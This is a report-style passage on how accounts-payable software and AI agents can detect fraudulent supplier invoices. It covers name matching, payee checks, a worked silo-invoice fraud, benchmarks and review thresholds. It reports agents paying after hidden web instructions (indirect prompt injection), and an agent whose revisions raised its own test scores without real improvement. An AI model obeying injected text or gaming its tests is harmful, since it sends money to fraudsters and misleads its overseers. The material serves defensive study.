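The software first normalises the names. It converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and sets aside legal forms such as "Inc.", which leaves "hartwel milling". This can remove details that distinguish one company from another. *Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities* (2019) reports that its system initially deleted legal forms, but some distinct companies' names differed in nothing else, so the system was changed to keep the legal form and give it less weight. In German, ü and ue are often two spellings of the same name, yet some companies' names differ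 only in such marks. The software should therefore store the original name alongside the normalised one.

The software then searches for an exact match on the tax or company number, which is the first step for Microsoft's agent. If the number is on file, the software has found the supplier's record, however the sender spelled the name.

If the number is missing or illegible, the software has to compare names. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into another. A computer builds it up from shorter pieces:

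d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one name and the first j of the other, and c is 0 if characters i and j are the same and 1 if they differ. The distance between an empty string and any other string is the other string's length. Turning "hartwel milling" into "hartwell milling" takes one insertion, and turning "hartwel milling" into "hartley mailing" takes four substitutions.

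Another method cuts each name into overlapping runs of three characters, called trigrams, such as "har", "art" and "rtw". If A and B are the two names' sets of trigrams, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of trigrams they share divided by the number that occur in either.

| Candidate | Edit distance | Trigrams shared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| hartwell milling | 1 | 12 of 15 | 0.80 |
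| hartley mailing | 4 | 4 of 22 | 0.18 |
| delmar racking | 11 | 1 of 24 | 0.04 |

Both methods select the mill. Trigram matching works better when the word order changes, since "milling hartwell" still shares 11 of 17 trigrams with the mill's name.

A neural network can help here by turning each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The software compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine, u·v / (|u||v|). "Hartwell Flour" might score close to "Hartwell Milling" even though the second words share no trigrams. Gupta tested such methods on the harder task of linking suppliers to their parent companies. Where different names shared a distinctive word, embeddings found 64.3% of the true links, compared with 49.9% for trigrams. Embeddings also wrongly linked 6.5% of the unrelated firms that shared a distinctive word, compared with 4.6% for trigrams.

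### Adding up evidence from several fields

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method for combining fields in 1969. For each field, m is the probability that two records agree if they belong to the same firm, and u is the probability that they agree if they belong to different firms. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) explains that developers can estimate both by counting agreements among pairs of records already known to belong to the same firm or to different firms. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the total, and one that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

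Suppose the "Hartwel" invoice shows the mill's tax number, a postal code that the mill shares with Hartley Mailing, and a bank account that isn't on file. The values of m and u below are invented.

| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees | Hartwell | Hartley | Delmar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 0.96 | 0.01 | +6.6 | −4.6 | +6.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| Tax number | 0.97 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −5.1 | +13.2 | −5.1 | −5.1 |
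| Postal code | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 | +5.5 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| Bank account | 0.98 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Total | | | | | +19.7 | −9.8 | −18.6 |

The method uses two thresholds. If these were 10 and 0, the software would link the invoice to any record that scored above 10, reject any below 0, and send those in between to a person. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that the rule is optimal in the sense that, for fixed rates of false links and false rejections, it sends as few pairs as possible to a person.

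The mill's total of 19.7 multiplies the odds that the invoice belongs with the mill's record by more than 800,000, even though the money would go to an unknown account. The sum assumes that the fields are independent given whether the records match. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) attributes this assumption to Fellegi and Sunter's own methods for estimating m and u. Honest errors may be roughly independent, but a forger can copy the name, tax number and postal code from one stolen invoice, so the three agreements together provide little more evidence than any one of them.

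The total is therefore useful for finding the right record but not for deciding whether to pay. Once the software has found the mill's record, it should separately compare the account on the invoice with the one on record and hold the payment if they differ, however high the total.

### Match, near match and no match

The bakery's lookup can have three outcomes. It is a match if the tax number and the normalised name both agree with the same active record. It is a near match if the invoice resembles a record but an identifying detail differs, for example if the name is missing a letter, or the name is right but the tax number is wrong. It is no match if nothing on file resembles the invoice, as with Delmar's first one.

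An invoice with a matching supplier name can go on to the account check and the three-way match. An invoice with no match goes to whoever approves new suppliers. If the name is a near match, a person needs to see both versions side by side, because the sender could be the mill, a different company or an impostor.

Software can easily mistake a near match for an exact one. A language model that reads "Hartwel" may silently correct it to "Hartwell", and a search for similar names may return Hartwell's record without showing that the names differed. The agent should record which step found the supplier and pass that on to the approver.

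### When a small difference is worse than a large one

Ordinary novelty scores rise with distance from known names, so they rank a near match such as "Hartwel Milling" as less suspicious than a completely unfamiliar name. The near match is often more suspicious, because impostors choose names that resemble a real supplier's. Honest new suppliers choose their names without looking at the bakery's master file, so their names are seldom one letter away from a name in it.

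The effect is strongest for email domains, the part of an address after the @. The invented figures below describe invoices that claim to come from a supplier already on file.

| Sender's domain | Honest invoices | Fraudulent invoices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on file | 94% | 40% | 0.4 |
| One or two characters different | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| Unrelated | 5.9% | 30% | 5 |

A look-alike domain multiplies the odds of fraud by 300, and an unrelated one by 5. If the score rises with distance from the supplier's known domain, any threshold low enough to flag look-alikes also flags every unrelated domain, and reviewers see the unrelated ones first. Treating near matches as a separate outcome avoids this.

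A near match in the supplier name printed on an invoice is weaker evidence of fraud than a near match in the sender's email domain. An impostor can print the supplier's exact name but has to imitate its domain, because the real one is taken. Scanning errors also produce names that are one letter off. "Hartwel" on a faint scan is probably a misreading of "Hartwell", but the same spelling in the sender's email address can't be a scanning error, because the address arrives as text.

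People can't spot some imitations by eye, because the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а are different characters but look the same in most typefaces. Other pairs, such as 0 and O, or rn and m, are easy to confuse. Edit distance is a poor measure of this visual similarity, since replacing m with rn counts as two edits, as many as a change that anyone would notice.

A detector can detect look-alike characters by replacing each character with a standard one of the same shape and comparing the names again. If the names match only after the replacement, the sender may have used look-alikes. But if the software makes the replacement during normalisation and discards the original, the imitation becomes an exact match. Reading the page as an image can have the same effect, because a text-recognition program will probably output an ordinary Latin a in place of the look-alike.

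### Honest reasons for a mismatch

Genuine suppliers' names often fail to match too.

| Cause | In the master file | On the invoice | What usually resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | Hartwell Milling Incorporated | Hartwell Mlg. Inc. | trigram similarity |
| Transliteration | Müller Ovens | Mueller Ovens | a spelling rule |
| Reading error | Hartwell Milling | Hartwe11 Milling | the tax number or a second look |
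| Trading name | J. & P. Osei LLC | Sunrise Eggs | a list of trading names |
| Merger | Hartwell Milling Inc. | Norbury Foods Group | ownership records or a phone call |

Better string comparison can fix the first three but not the last two, where the names have nothing in common. In Gupta's collection, 23.5% of the true links between suppliers and their parents were of this type, such as the link between Blue Aerospace and its parent, HEICO. No method found more than 4.7% of these links. The links are mostly real. When Gupta checked 794 of them against lists of subsidiaries that parent companies had filed with the US securities regulator, 64.2% appeared there.

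Gupta also tried to remove false links automatically by looking for parents whose names were unlike their subsidiaries'. The rule caught some errors but also flagged a genuine corporate group, because the two look the same from the names alone. The bakery has the same difficulty with an invoice from "Norbury Foods Group" that supposedly replaces the mill's.

Ownership records help, but they contain errors and can lag behind a merger. Two versions of the same US government register named the same parent for only 73.8% of the 248 firms that Gupta compared. For a supplier as important as the mill, an employee can call the number already on file and add the new name to the record if the mill confirms it.

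### Familiar details in an unfamiliar combination

Suppose an invoice from the mill lists the dairy's bank account. The mill and the account are both on file, so looking them up separately finds nothing wrong. To detect the mismatch, the software has to check whether the two are on file together. The same applies to a known supplier with an unknown email domain, or with an account in a country where it has never had one.

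The surprise of a new account depends on how long the supplier has used the old one. If n invoices in a row have named the same account, a simple estimate called Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next one names a different account as

P(new account) = 1 / (n + 2)

After 60 invoices from the mill, this probability is 1.6%, and −log P gives a novelty score of 4.1. For a supplier with two past invoices, the probability is 25% and the score is 1.4. The rule uses no information about fraud, but it shows why a change from a long-standing supplier deserves more attention than one from a supplier the bakery has barely dealt with.

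Several changes at once are harder to assess because they may share a cause. A company that has just bought the mill, for example, may change the mill's name, domain and bank in the same month. If the mill's email domain had also stayed the same for 60 invoices, multiplying the two probabilities would put the chance of both changing at once at about 0.03%, which is too low because it treats the changes as independent. The bakery can only find out whether this is a takeover or an impostor by asking a contact it had before the changes.

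The software should compare the bank account on the invoice with past payments as well as with the supplier master file, in case someone has already added a fraudster's account to the file.

### Asking the payee's bank

The bakery's own records can't show who holds an unfamiliar account, but several countries now have schemes that let a payer check the holder's name with the bank that runs the account. Open Banking Expo reports that the UK's Confirmation of Payee, launched in 2020, covers over 99% of transactions through Faster Payments and CHAPS, two of the country's main bank transfer systems. It carries out more than 2.1 million checks a day.

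The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for payment providers in the euro area on 9 October 2025. Providers in the rest of the EU have until July 2027. The European Payments Council, which writes the scheme's rulebook, counted 2,743 participating providers in the euro area and 25 outside it in April 2026 (EPC, 2026). In the US, the Federal Reserve introduced a payee name tool for financial institutions in January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026). The bakery pays in dollars, so whether it can run such a check probably depends on its bank.

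*A match made in heaven* (Euro Banking Association, 2025) describes how the EU check on payee names works. The payer enters a name and an account number. Before the payer can authorise the transfer, the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its own records and returns one of four results: match, close match, no match or verification not possible. With a close match, the payer also sees the account holder's real name. The payer then decides whether to go ahead.

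This check helps catch a swapped account number. If the bakery enters "Hartwell Milling Inc." with someone else's account number, the two should not match. But the bakery has to take the name from its master file. If its agent copies the name from the invoice, a fraudster can write "payable to our collection partner, Voss Services" above an account in that name, and the two will match. The EBA note suggests that banks advise companies to print the correct name on their invoices and ask customers to use it. That prevents honest mismatches, but if a payer follows this advice on a forged invoice, both the name and the account number come from the forger.

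Published results show how often names match, not how often the check is right. Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, reported in *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg* that 60% of early checks gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% were not possible. In France, Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of 180 million transactions in the first month gave a full or partial match.

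Nearly all the failed matches must come from honest payments. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, the French body that monitors payment security, puts fraud at 0.041% of the value of instant transfers, far below Luxembourg's 14%. None of these sources reports how many fraudulent payments received a match.

Evidence on losses is encouraging but indirect. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team that built the UK service, reports that claims for payments sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of all payments since launch. It also reports that losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20–40%. These are comparisons over time, so other anti-fraud measures may account for part of the change.

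The EU scheme also has no common rule for comparing names, and each payee's bank sets its own. The Polish bank PKO BP says in *Safer euro payments* (2026) that it treats a difference in legal form as a close match. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) warns that an abbreviated legal form can produce a "no match" result at some banks. The EBA note adds that long names may be cut off, virtual accounts may show only the main holder's name, and people who see frequent warnings may start to ignore them. The French report notes that the check may be unavailable for international or foreign-currency transfers.

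Companies can also skip the check when they submit several payments together, which is how many of them pay their suppliers. In January 2026, companies opted out for 80% of the files of ordinary euro transfers and 67% of the files of instant transfers that they sent to Deutsche Bank through a common banking standard. Deutsche Bank attributes the slow uptake partly to missing support in companies' payment software.

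Even when a company runs the check, its software may not stop a payment for a near match. Convera's *Verification of Payee* describes one payment firm's rule, in place since June 2026, that payments in a euro file proceed automatically if the name is a close match or verification isn't possible. This avoids delaying thousands of honest payments over differences like "Ltd" and "Limited". But some unrelated companies have names that differ only in legal form, so a payment meant for Hartwell Milling Inc. could go to Hartwell Milling LLC without anyone at the bakery having to approve the difference.

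## How an agent comes to approve a fraudulent invoice from an unfamiliar source

Lookups, novelty scores and payee checks all produce warnings, but a warning prevents a payment only if a person or program acts on it. In the invented case below, the bakery pays a fraudulent invoice even though its system produces a warning at almost every step. The bakery's agent has more freedom than Microsoft's or Ramp's. It can create supplier records and approve repair and maintenance invoices under $5,000 without a purchase order.

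### An invoice for cleaning a silo

Hartwell Mill Services LLC emails the bakery a PDF invoice for $4,850 for the yearly cleaning and inspection of its flour silo, but nobody has cleaned the silo. Hartwell Milling, the flour mill, has no such subsidiary. A fraudster registered the company last month under a name that sounds like the mill's and opened a bank account in that name.

The email comes from a domain that the bakery has never received email from. That signal disappears when an office clerk forwards the email to the invoice mailbox, because the agent sees the clerk's familiar address as the sender. Any detector that checks only the last sender will therefore miss the unfamiliar domain. The clerk could have stopped the invoice at this step by asking who ordered the work.

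The agent then reads the page correctly, with a field confidence of 0.99 for every item. The fraudster used a common invoice template, so the layout has a low novelty score compared with invoices from all suppliers. The bakery has no earlier invoices from this sender, which is itself a warning sign, but a detector that falls back on the comparison with all suppliers hides that sign. If the bakery lets the agent proceed when confidence is above 0.95, the invoice passes that check too, although the 0.99 shows only that the agent copied the page correctly.

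The supplier lookup gives the clearest warning. The tax number is not on file, and the closest name on file is Hartwell Milling, with a trigram similarity of 0.50. But the agent's job is to process invoices, and it has a tool for creating suppliers, so it can treat the missing record as a gap to fill.

If the agent finds no record for Hartwell Mill Services, it may create one by copying the name, tax number and bank account from the invoice. Later lookups then find the supplier, and the account on the invoice matches the account on file, but the agent has learned nothing new about the sender.

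The other option is to choose the nearest name and attach the invoice to the mill's record, which gives the invoice the mill's five years of history. If the bakery then pays the account already on file, the $4,850 goes to the real mill and the fraud fails. But if the agent replaces the account on file with the one on the invoice, the fraudster gets the $4,850 and probably the next payment for flour.

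A hard block on unknown payees would stop both versions of this fraud, provided that it covers account numbers as well as names. So would a rule that only a person outside the approval process can add a supplier or change an account, if that person checks. In the *Journal of Accountancy*'s *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, one expert recommends confirming that a supplier is real before adding it to the system.

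The agent next tries to match the invoice to other records. Cleaning produces no receiving report, and the bakery requires no purchase order for maintenance under $5,000, so there is nothing to match. The lack of an order is another warning, but the agent relies instead on an email thread the fraudster attached, in which the bakery's production manager appears to agree to the price. Arun Chauhan, a fraud lawyer quoted in *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, estimates that AI can produce such a thread, with the right names, logos and time zones, within 10 minutes. ICAEW also lists an amount just below an approval limit as a red flag. The production manager could have quickly told the agent whether the agreement was real, but the agent doesn't ask because the thread already appears to confirm it.

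By the time the invoice reaches approval, every check has a good result.

| Check | Result | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier is on file | yes | the invoice, through the new record |
| Account matches the record | yes | the invoice, through the new record |
| Fields read correctly | 0.99 | the invoice |
| Someone ordered the work | yes | an email thread from the sender |
| Amount is under the limit | yes | the bakery's own rule |

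Only the last check uses information the sender did not supply, and the fraudster chose the amount to pass it. A second agent approving the first one's work would see the same five results, so dividing the work between two agents adds little protection. The approver needs either the original "no match" result or information from outside the file.

At payment, the bank's name check returns a match because the account belongs to a company called Hartwell Mill Services LLC. A phone call could still stop the transfer if the caller uses the mill's number from the supplier master file and asks whether the mill has a cleaning business. The number on the invoice reaches the fraudster, and one found through a web search might too, since anyone who can register a company can build it a website. For a new supplier with no link to a known one, the best person to ask is the employee who supposedly placed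 the order.

The agent would be more likely to approve the next invoice from Hartwell Mill Services. The supplier now has a record, a past layout and a completed payment, which have lowered its novelty score.

### The same fraud on human staff

People have approved much larger payments in a similar way. Between about 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian named Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies. According to *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer that did regular multimillion-dollar business with both victims. He opened accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. The victims then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, with instructions to send what they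 owed to those accounts.

The U.S. Attorney's Office does not name the companies, but CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, identifies them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million. It names the manufacturer as Quanta. CyberScoop also reports that Rimasauskas sent the companies fraudulent invoices. But according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the companies owed the money for real goods and services, and the forged invoices, contracts and letters went to banks to justify the large transfers.

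If the official account is right, a three-way match would not have caught the fraud, because the orders and deliveries were genuine. A lookup by name would have found the real supplier. Even a modern payee check would probably have returned a match, since the bank accounts belonged to a company with exactly the right name. The unfamiliar part was that an Asian manufacturer appeared to be using accounts in Latvia and Cyprus. A call to someone the victims already knew at the manufacturer would have exposed the fraud.

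In December 2019 a judge sentenced Rimasauskas to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. According to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*, both companies said they had recovered most of the money.

The table compares the three controls, and the bank's name check, across the two versions of the silo invoice and the Rimasauskas fraud.

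| Control | Silo invoice, new record | Silo invoice, mill's record changed | Rimasauskas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block on unverified payees | stops it | stops it if the block covers accounts | stops it if the block covers accounts |
| Set-up separate from approval | stops it if the second person checks | only if changing an account counts as set-up | only if changing an account counts as set-up |
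| Call to an independently obtained number | stops it if the call goes to the mill | stops it | stops it |
| Bank's name check | match, no help | close match or no match | match, no help |

A block or a separate set-up step only gives someone a chance to check. If the person who lifts the block looks only at the invoice, the fraud still goes through, one step later.

Sometimes a fraudulent invoice comes from a supplier's real email address. ICAEW describes an Australian construction firm that paid one such invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024, after criminals broke into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank got most of the money back.

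The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to a fraudster in April 2025. Luckily for the city, the FBI had gotten the receiving account frozen a month earlier, after a home buyer in Missouri sent $1.3 million to it. The receiving bank therefore questioned the new transfer, and the city's bank recalled it. Because the account was new to the city, no score computed from the city's own records could have shown that it belonged to a fraudster.

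### How common it is

These frauds belong to a category called business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to redirect payments. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. That was up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. The category also includes frauds on home buyers, like the one in Missouri, so supplier fraud accounts for only part of the total, but the figures also leave out losses that companies did not report.

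Speed matters in recovering stolen money. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze such money in 3,900 cases of all types and froze 58% of it, or $679 million.

In AFP's 2026 survey of 465 finance professionals, 76% said their organisation had experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in the previous year. AFP puts business email compromise at 74%, but describes this in one place as a share of all organisations and in another as a share of those that experienced fraud. Invoice fraud was a source of the fraud at 26% of the organisations that experienced it, and at 40% of large ones with more than 100 payment accounts.

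According to AFP, about 20% of these attempts succeed. Among organisations that experienced fraud, 48% of those with less than $1 billion in revenue lost money, compared with 66% of larger ones. Smaller organisations were more likely to recover nothing.

In the survey, 63% of users rated calling an authorised contact on a number from official records "very effective", more than for any of the other seven measures against fraudulent emails. These ratings are opinions, and nobody tested the measures against each other. Although 94% of organisations say they already make such calls, the losses from email fraud suggest that staff sometimes skip the call or, like the company that rang the number in the email, call the wrong person.

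### Has an AI agent paid a fake invoice?

A web search found no documented case of an AI agent paying a fraudulent supplier invoice. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. Few agents yet have the authority to approve and pay invoices, and companies seldom publicise such losses. A company might also record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without mentioning the software involved.

The nearest case involves websites. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry with a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, covers two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Attackers hid instructions in web pages, and AI agents that read the pages made unauthorised payments and trusted fake sites. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, could also work through hidden text in a PDF.

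The silo invoice, though, is an ordinary request for money with no hidden instructions. The agent does what the bakery built it to do, and a filter for malicious instructions would not flag the invoice.

### Tests of agents that buy from strangers

Without real cases, the best evidence comes from simulations. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 AI models each run online shops for a simulated year, five times. Each model started with ¥100,000 and bought stock from a list of 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, based the products and suppliers on data from the company's shopping platforms.

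Some of the fraudulent suppliers cheat before the deal, by charging up to about one and a half times the honest minimum price or by pushing membership fees and promising discounts that never arrive. Others quote normal prices and cheat afterwards, by delivering only 60% to 70% of the order or sending defective goods. Nothing identifies a fraudulent supplier in advance, and its opening price lies within the honest range.

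| Model | Spending that went to fraudulent suppliers | Average assets at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥259,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (high) | 1.99% | ¥301,000 |
| Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥805,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥1,431,000 |
| GLM 5.2 (max) | 19.68% | ¥115,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥1,100 |

The middle column overstates the loss, because many of these suppliers delivered at least part of the order. It is also noisy. For 15 of the 18 models, the standard deviation across the five runs was larger than the average, and the same GLM model appears near both ends of the table under different settings. Still, business success did not guarantee caution, since GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud.

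All the models contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as those suppliers' share of the list would predict, but they differed in how often a contact led to an order. GPT-5.6 Sol placed orders after 31.7% of these contacts, and Claude Opus 4.7 after 4.0%. The crude scam led the models to pay only three membership fees in 90 simulated years. More than half of the money that reached fraudulent suppliers was spent on defective goods.

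The finding most relevant to novelty is that, of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, fraudulent suppliers also made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. A check that applies only to new suppliers would have covered only the first order from each. In the simulation, no message connects a bad batch to the supplier that sent it, so the agents would have had to work that out themselves, whereas the bakery's staff know who delivered the mouldy flour.

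These agents negotiated purchases and did not approve invoices. Their suppliers also existed and mostly delivered something, whereas Hartwell Mill Services delivered nothing.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) tests detectors instead of agents. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which makes the detector they tested. The benchmark simulates agents that pay for small online services, and it includes 20 classes of fraud and error based on data from real transactions. In six of the 20, the seller is who it claims to be but overcharges, for example by charging above its listed price or adding a fee.

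With a threshold set using only honest traffic, the detector flagged 6.5% of new honest sessions. It did no better than chance on eight of the 20 classes, including four of the six with a genuine seller.

| Class | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Claimed identity differs from the authenticated one | 100% |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 90% |
| Hidden extra charges added in stages | 43% |
| Payee's address swapped for another | 6% |
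| Genuine seller overcharges | 3% |
| Honest sessions, for comparison | 6.5% |

Each class has only about 30 sessions, so the individual figures could be off by almost 20 percentage points. Overcharges are hard to tell from honest purchases because honest prices in the simulation also vary. Overcharges run from 1.15 to 1.70 times the quoted price, but 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 1.15 times the quote. Catching more overcharges would mean refusing about a fifth of the honest purchases.

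The 6% for swapped payees is more worrying, since Rimasauskas relied on a swapped payee. The bakery should be able to do much better, because it pays the same suppliers every month and has a verified account on file for each.

Srivastava and Paul also ran garak, a widely used security scanner for language models, over the agents' written reasoning. Its jailbreak detectors caught a jailbreak that the researchers supplied as a control, but garak caught none of the four kinds of problem that show up in an agent's reasoning, such as a plan to split a payment to stay under a limit.

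### Tests of agents that review invoices

*Agentic Commerce Bench* contains no invoices. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) does, but it tests whether a model can build an agent. In one of its seven tasks, the model must build an agent that compares supplier invoices with contracts and company policy and flags the ones that a person should review. The model can question a simulated employee and look at sample data. The researchers then run the finished agent on 60 invoices that the model has never seen.

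The sample data contains no examples of several of the fault types, so the model can learn about them only through queries. Similarly, if a company's past invoices include no fraud from an invented supplier, an agent built from those invoices would have no example of it.

The score depends mostly on whether the agent flags the right invoices, and partly on whether it names the fault and explains it. Each model builds the agent three times. The benchmark takes the lowest of the three scores for each invoice, then averages those. If any build doesn't run, the whole score is 0.

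Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in one set-up, but 26% when the researchers also told it to write its own tests and improve the agent until it passed them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model scored higher when it wrote tests (82%) than when it did not (55%). GPT-5.5's scores ranged from 0% to 81%. Each set-up had only three builds, so much of this variation is luck, but a company that commissions a single agent is exposed to the same luck.

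Two people who could use Claude Opus 4.8 as an assistant each scored 99% on the task and rated its difficulty 2 out of 5. The model alone averaged 72%. One likely reason for the gap is that people asked better questions. Across all seven tasks, people drew out 83% of the requirements that the simulated employee was holding back, while the best model drew out 65%.

The models' own tests were also poor predictors of performance on unseen invoices. In one build of the invoice agent, a revision raised the score on the model's own tests by 55 percentage points but left the score on the unseen invoices unchanged. The typical test set had seven or eight examples. A bakery about to let an agent approve invoices should therefore write some of the test invoices itself, including one from a supplier that does not exist.

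### Should a flag stop the payment?

A 2026 release of Sage Intacct, an accounting program, flags invoices with unusual amounts or from email addresses that it doesn't recognise as a supplier's. Sage Intacct's *Identify high-risk transactions using AI-driven anomaly detection for AP Automation* says that these flags do not prevent anyone from posting the invoice to the accounts. The column that displays the flags is hidden by default, so users have to create a custom view to see it. A company may still require approval before paying a posted invoice, but the approver may be looking at a different screen. Microsoft's block on new supplier records takes the opposite approach.

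One good reason not to block unfamiliar invoices is that most are legitimate, and a new supplier that waits six weeks for its first payment may ask for cash in advance next time. An unusual amount may just mean a large order before a holiday. Someone also has to lift every block, and reviewers who face too many start lifting them by habit, so that a block becomes no more than a warning that delays payment. Srivastava and Paul make a related point about evidence from past behaviour when they argue that a system can't refuse everything without a history, because every new customer lacks one.

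The argument for blocking unfamiliar invoices is that an informational flag only helps if someone reads it. A clerk who handles every invoice may notice the flag, but an agent that approves invoices at night will keep approving them unless its designers made it stop when one is flagged. Paying a fraudulent invoice is also worse than paying a legitimate one late, because the company can apologize for the delay but may never recover the stolen money.

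Reviewing an invoice of ordinary size is affordable. The median payment in Srivastava and Paul's study was $0.007, so a $1 review cost 143 times the median payment, and they conclude that nobody can review such payments one by one. By their calculation, the cost of review becomes negligible at a median payment of $500.

Suppose the bakery gets six invoices a month from new suppliers and spends 15 minutes verifying each, at $40 an hour. That is $10 per supplier, or $60 a month. If every fraud costs $4,850 and the check always works, the checks pay for themselves when at least one new supplier in 485 is fraudulent. The bakery can't know its fraud rate that precisely, and no check catches every fraud. But AFP's figures suggest that the risk is not negligible, and preventing a single larger loss would pay for many more checks.

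Blocking only the payment also weakens the objection about delay. The agent can read the invoice, assign it to an account and prepare the approval while someone verifies the supplier. If the invoice is due in 30 days, a call in the first week won't delay payment. Real emergencies are the exception, but AFP advises examining urgent payments closely because fraudsters often claim urgency too.

The bakery could reasonably hold every payment to an unverified account, because an account is either on the verified list or not, and one phone call can settle the matter. A layout score of 0.33 is less suited to blocking a payment, since it is a matter of degree and it isn't clear what a reviewer should do to clear it. The bakery could treat layout and amount as information for whoever makes the call.

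A hold also has to be enforced outside the agent. An instruction such as "never pay unverified suppliers" is one more piece of text for the agent to weigh against the invoice, the email thread and, in the attacks that Zscaler documented, the attacker's hidden instructions. If the payment software blocks payments to any account that is not on the verified list, and the agent has no permission to edit that list, the money is not sent even if the agent reaches the wrong conclusion about Hartwell Mill Services.

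## Setting the threshold: false alarms, base rates and calibration

Scores for layouts, amounts and sender details need a threshold, unlike a list of verified accounts. The threshold determines how many honest invoices people must check for each fraudulent one they find.

### Why most flags are not fraud

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a year, 10 of them fraudulent. Its detector flags 9 of the 10, along with 2% of the 9,990 legitimate invoices, or about 200. Only about 4% of the flagged invoices (9 of 209) are fraudulent.

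Few of the flagged invoices are fraudulent because honest invoices outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.90/0.02 = 45, but that only raises them from 1:999 to about 1:22. Even if the detector caught the tenth fraud, only 10 of 210 flagged invoices would be fraudulent, still under 5%. For half of the flagged invoices to be fraudulent, the detector could flag only 9 honest ones, fewer than one in a thousand.

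Even a perfect novelty detector would flag honest invoices, because honest new suppliers are unfamiliar too. Suppose 300 of the honest invoices come from new suppliers, while four of the ten frauds use invented suppliers and the other six impersonate known ones. A perfect detector of new suppliers would flag 304 invoices. It would detect new suppliers with no false alarms, no misses and an AUROC of 1, yet only 1.3% of the invoices it flagged would be fraudulent, and it would flag none of the six impersonations.

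### What a review is worth

Whether 4% is too low depends on what a review costs and what it saves. Let q be the probability that an invoice is fraudulent, R the cost of reviewing it, L the loss from paying a fraudulent one, and c the chance that a review exposes the fraud. A review is worth its cost if

q × c × L > R, or q > R / (c × L)

In the silo example, where a $10 review always catches fraud and a missed fraud loses $4,850, reviewing breaks even when one invoice in 485 is fraudulent. The fraud rate among the flagged invoices above is well over that. Each review costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $209, even though 96% of the flagged invoices have nothing wrong with them.

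To choose a threshold, a company should apply the rule to the extra invoices that a lower threshold would flag. Here are three possible thresholds for the same 10,000 invoices, with invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Honest invoices flagged | Cost of reviews | Loss from other frauds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 20 | $250 | $24,250 | $24,500 |
| Medium | 9 | 200 | $2,090 | $4,850 | $6,940 |
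| Low | 10 | 1,500 | $15,100 | $0 | $15,100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium adds 184 reviews and catches four more frauds, or one per 46 reviews. Lowering it from medium to low adds 1,301 reviews and catches only one more, which is worse than one in 485. The low threshold can still look worthwhile because, averaged over all the invoices flagged, one in 151 is fraudulent.

The rule also shows how strong the evidence has to be. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a flag justifies a $10 review if it multiplies the odds of fraud by more than about 2. The invented figures given earlier for an unfamiliar layout gave a ratio of 3, which is just enough. If tired reviewers catch only half of the frauds they see, the required ratio rises to about 4, and an unfamiliar layout alone no longer justifies a review.

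Using one threshold for all invoices is wasteful because the possible loss depends on the amount. Under the same assumptions, a $100 invoice is worth reviewing only if the chance of fraud is above 1 in 10, and a $48,500 invoice if it is above 1 in 4,850. But a company that never reviewed small invoices would soon attract small frauds, so it should still check some at random.

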